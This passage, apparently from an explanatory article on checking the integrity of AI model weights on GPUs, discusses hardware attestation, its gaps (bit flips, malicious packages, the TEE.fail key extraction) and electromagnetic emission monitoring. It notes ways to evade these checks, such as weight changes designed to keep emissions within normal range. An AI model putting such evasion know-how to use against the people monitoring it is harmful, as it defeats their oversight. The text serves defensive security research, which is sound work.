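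The same reasoning would be risky for weights on this GPU, because its main memory has neither encryption nor integrity tags, and a bit flip after loading would leave the signed report unchanged. The later B100 encrypts its main memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). On either GPU, an edit by a malicious package inside the protected program would also leave the report unchanged.

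Attestation is more useful if the operator repeats the measurement. Each time, the monitor sends a nonce, a small checking program hashes the weights in GPU memory, and the hardware signs the nonce, the digest and the program's identity together. The monitor then knows which program computed the digest and that the result is new. This works only if the checking program is isolated from the code that runs the model. Otherwise a malicious package could alter the checking program after launch, and the report would still identify the original.

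Attestation also depends on the secrecy of the signing keys. SecurityWeek reports that in the TEE.fail attack, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. They could then run AI workloads without protection while the attestation for Nvidia's GPUs still succeeded. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their threat model. This attack matters most to customers who rely on attestation because they don't trust the company that owns the machine.

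### Monitoring a GPU's emissions

Electronic circuits give off weak radio signals that depend on the data they process. A probe beside a GPU can record these signals and send them to a separate computer, so an attacker who controls the server can't alter the recording. *PowerAlert* (2017) criticises an earlier system for sending its measurements of a device's power use through software on that device, where an attacker could change them.

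Yilmaz and Keromytis, in *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations* (2024), tested the method on two inexpensive Nvidia cards, the Quadro P400 and the GT710. They recorded the signals while an intact image classifier ran, then altered one of its layers and compared the new signals with the old. In an early test, setting a random 20% of each layer's nodes to zero lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to roughly 84% but visibly changed the signals. Random noise in the weights changed the signals from later layers as well.

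The method did not reliably detect small numbers of zeroed nodes, particularly in convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across a whole image. Even the smaller alterations in the tests affected around 5% of a layer's nodes, whereas a damaging attack may change only one bit. According to the paper, an attacker could also design changes that keep the signals within their normal range. A busy data-centre GPU would be harder to monitor than the test cards because it processes a constantly changing mix of requests.

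Emissions are therefore better for detecting a large unauthorised change, such as a different model or an extra program, than for verifying individual weights. An operator could improve the comparison by recording emissions only while the GPU runs a fixed test input and nothing else, but the effect of a single flipped bit would probably still be too small to detect.
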